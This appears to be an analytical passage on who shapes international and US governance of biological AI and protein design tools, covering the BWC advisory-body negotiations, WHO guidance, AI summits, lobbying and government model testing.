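Anyone with an organiser and a room can hold a side event, a talk before the day's negotiations or over lunch that diplomats can choose to attend. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed 12 for the session of August 2026. At one, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory spent 45 minutes briefing diplomats on what frontier AI can and cannot do in biology. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security joined them. The programme included a discussion of how governments might respond but no request from the companies, so the event is evidence only that they had access to diplomats.

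The programme identifies no speaker from a protein design laboratory, though it leaves out some affiliations. Protein design came up the next day, when RAND presented an index that grades the risk of biological AI tools. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, RAND wants to identify the most dangerous abilities early without blanket restrictions on research. Protein designers would probably welcome that aim, but the diplomats heard it from people who rate the tools rather than build them.

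Designers' results can also reach the negotiations when the designers are not there. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that AI had designed viruses unknown in nature. He said the combination of AI and biology was creating security problems as well as scientific opportunities, as Guthrie recorded in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The scientists' work helped make the case for urgency, as it did in Jassi Pannu's testimony to Congress, and in both cases other people decided what it meant for policy.

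A side event can get closer to the negotiations when governments help organise it. The Johns Hopkins center held one with the governments of Panama and Peru on mirror biology, the study of molecules, and possibly organisms, built as mirror images of those in nature. The organisers suggested that a future scientific advisory body could follow the subject. Panama and Peru can raise that idea for a decision in the negotiations, which a research centre cannot do.

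#### A list of requests from 14 organisations

The most detailed requests on biological AI came from outside the protein design field. INHR, a non-governmental organisation based in Geneva and the United States, published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* in 2025. The recommendations grew out of a dialogue, mainly about military AI, that INHR and an American think tank ran for American, Chinese and other experts. In May 2024 the participants set up a working group on AI and biology, which met experts at the Convention in Geneva and at an AI conference in Shanghai.

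Its 20 recommendations cover both general-purpose models and capable biological ones. Three would affect academic designers directly:

- Governments could have developers assess the biosecurity risks of a biological model before they build it.
- Governments should consider whether to limit open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.
- Governments should create incentives, especially for academic laboratories, to develop safeguards.

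The wording is cautious, and INHR also asked governments to analyse the benefits of open release. The 14 endorsers include the Johns Hopkins center, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University and a military think tank in India. Most are policy or security organisations, and at least one is a working laboratory that studies photosynthesis.

INHR also suggested that the Convention's members consider a process for giving governments expert advice on AI and other emerging technologies. The members had already been negotiating one for three years, so their adopting a similar process would be poor evidence of INHR's influence.

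### The advisory body that states cannot agree on

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the Convention and asked it to recommend how to create two new mechanisms. One would review relevant science and advise governments, and the other would help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The conference did not create either mechanism. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the conference's decision on cooperation, which was only "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism.

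The scientific mechanism would have a large Review Group, open to scientists from every member state, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people. The committee would turn the Review Group's work into reports and recommendations. Temporary working groups could bring in outside specialists. Protein designers would most likely take part through these working groups, since a government may well give its regular place to an expert on disease or biodefence.

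#### The scientists who argued for it

Two international scientific bodies have promoted the idea. The International Science Council, whose members are 250 scientific unions, academies and similar organisations, formed an expert group in August 2024 with a grant from the Geneva Science–Policy Interface. The group held two online discussions with the diplomats leading on science. Forman and colleagues then published the group's advice to create an independent, geographically diverse body that would watch for new developments and could choose some of its own subjects. They said it would need expertise in AI and robotics, bioinformatics, epidemiology, ethics and several other fields.

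The council had good access, but its influence on the design is hard to show because its experts commented on a draft the diplomats had already written. Even the limit of 25 members was in the proposal they described. That limit also matches the size of the scientific board at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which diplomats already knew well.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, held a simulated meeting of an advisory body in Trieste, Italy, with AI as the test topic. According to its *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024), participants discussed how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, first together and then in two smaller groups. The academies had already held an online meeting on the same question in November 2023, which the InterAcademy Partnership (2024) cited in a later paper. Participants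 in Trieste did not try to write recommendations, so the simulation produced no position on how to govern design tools, and AI featured mainly as an example of why governments need regular advice.

#### Four sessions in a year

The Review Conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025. It has needed three more sessions since that December's began.

| Session | Text agreed by the end | Progress on scientific advice |
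|---|---|---|
| Seventh, December 2025 | About half | No final report; the last day went to the cooperation mechanism |
| Eighth, February 2026 | About 75%, including informal agreement | Reporting Committee set at up to 25 members |
| Ninth, August 2026 | 93.5%, including informal agreement | Review Group to report to governments every year |
| Tenth, December 2026 | Last five days of the group's mandate | Outcome not yet known |

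The percentages overstate how close delegations are to agreement. Delegations accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document, and if the document fails, they are not bound by the parts they accepted. The hardest disputes are also in the text they have not yet accepted.

Some of these disputes would affect how well the body could deal with AI. Several governments wanted its reports to require consensus, although many of them would accept a report that set out the experts' differing views. Speakers at UNIDIR's August event said that recording dissent is often more useful. It would be particularly useful for biological design tools, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous they are, and a report limited to what all the experts accept might contain very little.

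Speed is another difficulty. In February, governments disagreed about who could set up a temporary working group. Some wanted to leave this to the Review Conference, which might mean waiting five years to take up a question about a new kind of model. Others preferred to let the annual meeting of member states decide, or to use a written procedure in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. By August the delegations had settled the paragraph on creating these groups, but the chair had set aside the wider arguments about consensus and the powers of the annual meeting.

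Delegations have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments, though governments would nominate them. In August, delegations could not agree on what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest. That question would matter for protein designers, many of whom have founded companies.

#### Disputes that have little to do with science

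CBW Events reported that Iran and Russia have objected most in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft. Guthrie wrote in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had agreed with it. Russia's objections to how observers take part had reduced every annual meeting since 2022 to a formality. The United States has withheld agreement on other points, including references to geographical and gender balance and money from donors that are not member states.

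The scientific mechanism is also tied to the cooperation mechanism, because some delegations want the two to have equal standing. This connects scientific advice to a decades-old argument about whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological equipment and materials. A disagreement over export licences could therefore block the scientific proposal even if every government liked it, and protein designers could do little to prevent that.

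Delegations have also lost expertise. Before 2022, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works, but by February 2026 most of those diplomats had moved to other posts. Guthrie thought perhaps a handful of people with that experience remained in the delegations. How a question is put can strongly affect the answer, but many delegates imagined that governments simply ask a question and scientists answer it.

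The tenth session opened on 7 December with a video address by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He warned that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If the delegations agree, the next Review Conference could set up the advisory body in 2027. Meyer has urged the delegations to write decisions that the conference can put into effect immediately, since some might otherwise have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

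### The Tianjin guidelines

Scientists can also write a text themselves and ask governments to recognise it. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins center and the InterAcademy Partnership produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for codes of conduct in the life sciences. Under them, scientists and institutions should prevent misuse without hampering legitimate research. INHR suggested the guidelines, which are not specifically about AI, as a model for codes that governments might develop with AI and biotechnology companies.

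The guidelines had unusually good support for a scientists' document. The academies endorsed them, American and Chinese specialists had worked on them together, and China promoted them at the Convention. Five years later, delegations still disagreed about how the working group's report should refer to them. An earlier draft had governments "endorse" the guidelines, but by August 2026 the word was "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note of", China refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence.

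An American university had helped write the guidelines, so the American proposal is not evidence that the United States disagreed with their contents. A government may object to a text because of who sponsors it. Protein designers who wanted governments to recognise their 2024 commitments would run the same risk if one country adopted the commitments as its project. Laboratories can still use the guidelines or the commitments, whichever verb diplomats choose.

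### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives experts a more direct role by asking them to help write its guidance, which countries don't have to follow. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) offers principles, checklists and worked scenarios to governments, scientists, funders, publishers and companies. WHO intended it as a starting point for national rules and explicitly avoided setting standards.

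#### Who wrote the framework and what it covers

Emmanuelle Tuerlings of WHO prepared the document with funding from the Canadian government. She drew on three dialogues with academies, journals and funders in 2020, two consultation meetings and five expert working groups. The groups' members came from five continents and included virologists, ethicists, public health officials and specialists in biological weapons, but none listed an affiliation with a protein design or AI laboratory. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins center was rapporteur for two of the groups. WHO then took public comments for three weeks and sent the draft to outside reviewers.

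The framework still covers some computational work. WHO's 2010 guidance concentrated on infectious agents and toxins, while the new version also covers bioinformatics and fields that are merging with biology, including AI and machine learning. It warns that someone could misuse drug-discovery AI to find toxic molecules, and that existing rules may miss risks that arise where two fields meet. One of its seven scenarios is about mutational scanning, in which scientists measure the effects of many mutations in a protein. Biological AI models learn from such data.

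WHO published the framework in September 2022, before most of today's design tools existed. WHO planned to review the evidence and new technology three to five years later, so the review should fall between late 2025 and late 2027. Designers who want the next version to describe their tools accurately may have a better chance through this review than through the Convention, where they would need a government to speak for them.

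#### The advisory group

The experts best placed to influence that review sit on a 20-member WHO advisory group, which first met in January 2024. Cicero is a member of this group too. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and WHO can end an appointment at any time. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* lists AI among the subjects on which WHO wanted expertise. But the 19 members it names work mainly in biosafety, infectious disease, public health and security policy, and none is listed with a post in AI or protein design.

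The group has a team that follows advances in science and technology, according to the report of a June 2024 meeting (WHO, 2024). It also contributed to WHO's *Q&A on governing dual-use research*, a supplement for people whose role the framework had covered only briefly. Both are signs of interest in new technology, but neither amounts to advice on how governments should treat biological AI models.

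In September 2025, WHO also brought together journal publishers and editors, who named AI among the things that make it harder to judge whether a paper could be misused. They also discussed the tension between openness, which lets other scientists repeat a result, and the need to protect sensitive information, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. That discussion matters a lot to academic designers, because a journal can require code and weights for publication or decide to leave them out.

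### The AI summits

Governments have also discussed AI and biology at a series of summits. The first was at Bletchley Park in 2023, a week after the designers' Seattle meeting, and others followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The host government decides whom to invite, and the declarations are not binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. They were mainly worried about highly capable general-purpose models, but they also included specialised AI that could cause comparable harm, which could cover biological models.

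The same emphasis appears in the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review commissioned by governments at Bletchley and chaired by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covers general-purpose AI, so specialised biological tools come up mainly in the passages on biological weapons. The writing group for the first full edition, published in January 2025, included Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who works on DNA screening and had commented on Baker and Church's proposal. The report credits its writers as a group, so it is unclear whether she wrote the biology passages. She knows the design tools well, but she works on safeguards against their misuse.

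Biosecurity specialists from RAND and NTI also held a side event at the Paris summit. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, by Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, reports that participants wanted AI developers and biosecurity experts to share information in ways that protect privacy. They also discussed jointly developing access controls, secure computing and auditing. Academic designers disagree more about access controls than about any other measure, so it matters whether any of them attended.

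### Researchers outside North America and Europe

Scientists from Africa and Asia are much better represented in these forums than in the Washington meetings. At least nine of the 19 named members of WHO's advisory group hold posts in Africa, Asia or Australia, including Nigeria, Egypt, Uganda, Pakistan and Indonesia. The International Science Council's expert group had members from Egypt, India, Panama, the Philippines, Türkiye and Uganda. A sponsorship programme paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August 2026 session of the Convention.

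The circle of experts is still small. Ali Asy of Egypt and Maxwell Otim Onapa of Uganda, for example, belong to both the WHO group and the council's group. They can carry ideas between forums, but they cannot represent every laboratory in Africa. Few of these experts build biological AI models. The clearest exception to Western dominance among AI developers was the Shanghai laboratory's inclusion in the August briefing, but that briefing was about frontier AI.

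Delegations that attend the negotiations cannot always follow them. For most of the last three days of the August session, delegates worked behind closed doors in small groups, several of which met at the same time. Some smaller delegations, often with only one person available, told CBW Events that they could not keep up. When Niger proposed stronger wording on geographical representation in the scientific body, many delegations supported it and only the United States declined to join a consensus.

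Regional organisations have tried to fill some of the gaps. In December 2025 the NTS Centre, a research centre in Singapore, held a side event in Geneva on biosecurity in the Asia-Pacific and presented two of its reports. The non-profit AI Safety Asia worked with the UN's disarmament office on an exercise in August 2026 in which diplomats handled an outbreak linked to AI. Much of the money for such work comes from richer countries and Western donors. The European Union paid for the series that included the exercise, and the philanthropic group Founders Pledge supported the dialogue behind INHR's recommendations.

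International advice may matter most to countries that have no rules of their own. In 2021, 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of research that others could readily misuse, according to an index that Forman and colleagues cite. Uganda has tried out WHO's framework, and the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* introduces the project by describing how AI and biotechnology are coming together. A government that starts from such a framework may adopt much of it, so a sentence about design tools in the framework's next edition could have more effect in a country without its own rules than in the United States, which already has its own policies.

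## Whose expertise carries most weight: companies, academic designers or biosecurity specialists?

Officials in Geneva and Washington hear about biological AI mostly from companies and policy centres. Frontier AI companies have money for lobbying and control access to the most capable models. Biosecurity specialists have staff who can turn a concern into draft policy. Academic designers know from daily use what their tools can and cannot do. Each of these advantages matters more for some decisions than for others, so which group has the most influence depends on the rule under discussion.

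### Money, staff and technical knowledge

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google leading the spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Frontier developers are also spending more on lobbying each quarter. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026).

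Hardly any of this spending has a visible link to biosecurity. Anthropic's first-quarter disclosure (2026) listed subjects including export controls, energy, government purchasing and AI in health care, but not biosecurity or synthesis screening, though a general entry on AI and national security might cover biological weapons. In the second quarter, the company focused on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The money also buys contacts, as three of the seven lobbyists in the first-quarter disclosure had held government jobs, including one who was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

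DNA suppliers are more explicit. Twist Bioscience reported spending $75,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and listed "Gene synthesis screening" among its subjects, along with patents and intellectual property theft, according to the investor site Quiver Quantitative. That is about a twentieth of Anthropic's total for the first quarter of 2026. A lobbying record on ProPublica lists the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill, alongside bills on pandemic preparedness and patents. These disclosures give one total for all subjects, so they don't show how much was spent on screening.

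Lobbying disclosures also understate what biosecurity specialists do. Federal law does not count testimony to Congress, or answers to an agency's published request for comments, as lobbying. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, linked to the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, but neither specified a subject, according to Legis1. Research grants can be much larger. In 2023, Open Philanthropy granted RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, over four times what Anthropic spent on all its lobbying in the first half of 2026.

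Policy centres also have people to write long documents. The Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had 15 contributing authors, nine of them graduate students. Specialists can also work on the details of a bill. Section 6 of the Senate screening bill would have the White House plan how to consolidate biosecurity oversight, which many agencies now share. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), Sam Weiss Evans set out seven design requirements for an agency that could take on the consolidated oversight. The protein designers' closest equivalent is the single biosecurity fellowship at Rosetta Commons, which serves a community of hundreds of developers.

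Designers have technical knowledge that is hard to replace with money or staff. For example, they objected to using computing power as a measure of danger because they knew how small a useful model can be. Companies have private knowledge, because only they can see what users ask their models, and only they can give government testers a version without its safeguards.

### How governments oversee the two kinds of model

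The US government checks general-purpose models mainly through agreements between CAISI and developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from several agencies may take part, and tests can take place in classified settings.

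NIST did not report how many of the evaluations concerned biology, and did not mention specialised biological models. Google DeepMind develops both general-purpose and specialised biological models, but NIST described the agreement as covering "frontier AI capabilities", which may well leave out AlphaFold.

The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, it still had not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether any of it applied to biology.

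State and European laws add binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

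These laws barely apply to biological AI models. They define the models they cover partly by the ability to do many different tasks, which a model that only designs proteins lacks. Their thresholds for computing power are also high. California's is 10²⁶ operations, about 44 times what Evo 2's developers used. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, more than four times Evo 2's total. The EU also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research.

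| | General-purpose models | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|
| US government tests | Agreements between CAISI and five companies | No comparable agreements announced |
| California and New York laws | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Outside the definitions in practice |
| EU AI Act | Duties on developers, with more for the most capable models | Mostly outside the definition of general-purpose AI |
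| US research funding rules | No special rule for building models | Most purely computational work exempt; no money for making the most dangerous agents |
| Voluntary measures | Companies' own safety policies | The designers' 2024 commitments; NTI's guidance on managed access |

The division is becoming harder to defend as the two kinds of model converge. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Anthropic does not offer protein design to general users of its most capable model, because the same research abilities could help someone develop a weapon. A user without access can still download an academic design tool, though it takes more expertise to use.

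### Why biological models face fewer rules

#### Influence or absence?

Academic designers wanted most models to stay free of restrictions, and most have. But this pattern extends well beyond the officials they met. The definitions in California, New York and Brussels also leave out biological models, and the designers who invited OSTP to Seattle did not write those definitions. Scientists may have helped win the EU's research exemption, but it covers every scientific field, so protein designers may have played no part.

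Protein designers' absence from the debate explains more, and they are absent mainly for organisational reasons. CAISI can reach most of the leading American general-purpose models by negotiating with five companies. Protein designers work in many separate laboratories, and no organisation can sign an agreement for all of them. Even the designers who wrote to AISI could not speak officially for Rosetta Commons.

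Evans describes a "streetlight effect" in American biosecurity, in which agencies look for dangers only where their existing tools can find them. He was writing about biosecurity in general, but his description also fits model testing well. The government tests the models whose owners can hand them over and learns less about the others.

#### How much evidence of harm is there?

Officials might also have left biological models alone because the evidence against them is weaker. The evidence so far is about attempts, abilities and opinions, and people arguing about it often mean different kinds.

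The best evidence of attempted misuse comes from a company. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases since December 2025 in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, but it did not conclude that an attack was imminent.

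Those cases are known because Anthropic can monitor its users. Someone who downloads a protein design model can run it on a private computer, where the model's developers cannot see how it is used. The lack of similar reports about biological models is therefore poor evidence that nobody misuses them.

Evidence about what AI can do is more balanced. A Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a virus unlike any seen in nature. But Steph Guerra, the former OSTP and NIST official who led a new RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Some experts prefer specialised systems such as AlphaFold to AI agents, because a model that cannot plan and act by itself is more predictable. On this view, officials are right to start with general-purpose models.

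Expert opinion suggests a greater risk than either kind of evidence does. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts and found that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. But anticipating threats is these experts' job, and their judgements were not specifically about protein design tools. Even the *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* conceded that the evidence on present threats was mixed.

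Weak evidence probably reduced the pressure for rules on biological models. It would justify the gap better if the government had tested the models and found little to worry about. AISI's request for advice in 2024 could have led to such tests, but no programme followed. The ease of dealing with a few companies explains the gap better than either pressure from designers or a scientific finding that biological models are safe.

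### Do companies steer rules away from themselves?

Companies don't have to submit their models to CAISI, and the agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements". The consumer group Public Citizen analysed five years of lobbying data in *Generative Influence* (2026) and wrote that Congress had failed to regulate AI "in any meaningful way". The political fund Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on congressional candidates who favour lighter regulation. The chief executives of the main AI companies then signed a letter calling for compulsory rules on synthetic DNA, which other companies make.

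But the companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic also proposed compulsory tests for models like its own. Companies carry nearly all the legal duties that apply to AI models in this field, so if they have been trying to push biosecurity rules onto others, they have largely failed.

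The spending may have helped keep federal testing voluntary. Linking it to biosecurity is harder, because the companies were lobbying about AI regulation as a whole, and a company that opposes all compulsory testing doesn't need to argue about biology. Anthropic's disclosure also doesn't mention biosecurity.

#### The warning about capture in synthesis rules

DNA suppliers are a better example of companies that influence their own rules. Epstein and colleagues recount that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, several years before the government issued any guidance. Suppliers therefore already had working practices when officials began writing that guidance. They also affect how federal requirements work in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is not yet clear how the International Gene Synthesis Consortium will interpret federal screening requirements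 and build them into its own protocol.

This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. Hopkins and her co-author, Ishan Mehta, support compulsory screening but warn that it could entrench the largest suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply. If compliance cost every supplier a hypothetical $200,000 a year, it would take 10% of revenue from a firm with annual sales of $2 million but only 0.05% from a firm with sales of $400 million. The larger firm might support the rule partly because of that difference.

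In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) reply that uniform standards would prevent capture and support innovation. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for screening. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expect a broadly similar result in the United States. That figure is a good argument for screening, but it does not answer the warning, because the public can gain £3.50 for every £1 spent even if the cost drives small suppliers out of business.

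Their case for uniform rules is stronger when applied to careless competitors, because the rules would stop those firms from saving money by not screening. Free screening software lowers the cost of screening for small firms, but they still need staff to check customers and investigate suspicious orders.

Hopkins and Mehta suggest reducing the risk through a larger market for independent screening services and public NIST standards that any new firm can follow. They caution that the government could shrink the market by requiring outside screening before reliable tests and enough services exist. The White House has since made approved screeners central to its policy. If NIST approves only a few firms, some of the large suppliers' market power could pass to them.

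### Do specialists and their funders decide which risks matter?

Most of the people who give officials draft policy on this subject work at policy centres, and a few philanthropies fund much of their work. RAND, for example, combines funding, research and government experience. It received the large 2023 grant, its chief executive had worked in the White House, and a former official who had handled AISI's questions on biological models wrote its 2026 report. The report gives officials both a description of the problem and nine proposed measures, including restrictions on some biological tools and data.

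Specialists also decide which harms receive attention. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* criticises earlier assessments for concentrating on people who intend harm. AI will probably help more people, including hobbyists and those working in poorly equipped laboratories, attempt ambitious experiments, and some of them may cause accidents. Accidents are more common than attacks, though usually less serious. A government that thinks mainly about terrorists may watch DNA orders closely but neglect training and equipment in laboratories with harmless aims.

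The criticism also shows that specialists disagree, since GovAI is itself a policy research centre. Funding has not produced a single message either. RAND's experiment with language models had a fairly reassuring result, and Guerra's remark about dangerous thresholds was hardly alarmist. Scientists outside the policy centres, including Baker and Church, had also warned of the risks.

Biosecurity specialists have been much better at setting the agenda than at getting their proposals adopted. They supplied much of the vocabulary for managed access, data tiers and tests before release. But in September 2026 Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins was still arguing for government reviews of "most powerful models", and his center's request for compulsory tests of risky biological models had not been met. Specialists have had more success with screening, where suppliers, AI companies and both political parties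 wanted something similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to write the screening requirement into law because a new administration might otherwise reverse it. Congress still hasn't done so, despite years of drafting by specialists.

### Are designers too little heard?

No academic protein designer testified at the six main hearings, and few sat on the advisory bodies that discussed their tools. The Harvard project's research coordinator was a doctoral student in synthetic biology, and the project consulted experts at companies and universities. But its chapter on prevention has about 19 pages on the biological risks of general-purpose models and only about four on the governance of biological AI tools. The difference may simply reflect how much more governments and companies have done about general-purpose models.

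Designers' absence matters most when a proposal depends on how laboratories work. Guerra told Owens that open biological tools and data, including those from universities, worried her more than companies' proprietary ones. She accepted that open biology helps discovery and saves lives, and suggested tiered access so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. A designer could have told her whether such a system would let other laboratories modify a model or only query it, which can determine whether a restricted tool remains useful to academic researchers.

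However, designers have so far lost little by staying mostly quiet on policy. Federal rules still don't restrict most of their computational work, and officials learn about their research through specialists' citations. The leading laboratories can also meet with officials when they want to.

Designers' absence has hurt them mainly by depriving them of support. After AISI changed its name and priorities, nobody in Washington kept pressing for the testing kits and other help they had requested. They are also poorly placed if an accident or a scare turns opinion against them, because officials would probably start from published proposals, most of which biosecurity specialists wrote.

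### Are designers too close to their own tools?

Designers want other scientists to use and cite their models, so they have a reason to see the benefits more clearly than the dangers. Despite the 2024 commitments, developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers argued in *Science* in 2026 that other areas of life science would not tolerate this. A laboratory that skips such an assessment may believe its model is harmless, but it has not given anyone else a way to check.

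Some designers have nevertheless produced evidence that could lead to restrictions on their own field. Baker helped start Microsoft's study of screening software. About half the designers who answered Curtis's survey also had concerns about published work, so the field has more doubts about its own work than its public statements suggest.

Companies and biosecurity specialists have similar conflicts of interest. Anthropic wrote the report on misuse of its own models, and it sells access to them. Specialists have published positions to defend.

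The government could give designers a limited role rather than exclude them. They could help write the tests, because they know which results would be meaningful and which a developer could easily manipulate. Someone without a stake in the model could then run the tests and decide how to act on the results. CAISI already has part of this arrangement with frontier companies, which supply models and technical help while government staff do the measuring. A university laboratory would also need money for the work, so the Johns Hopkins center suggested adding the cost of outside testing to research grants.
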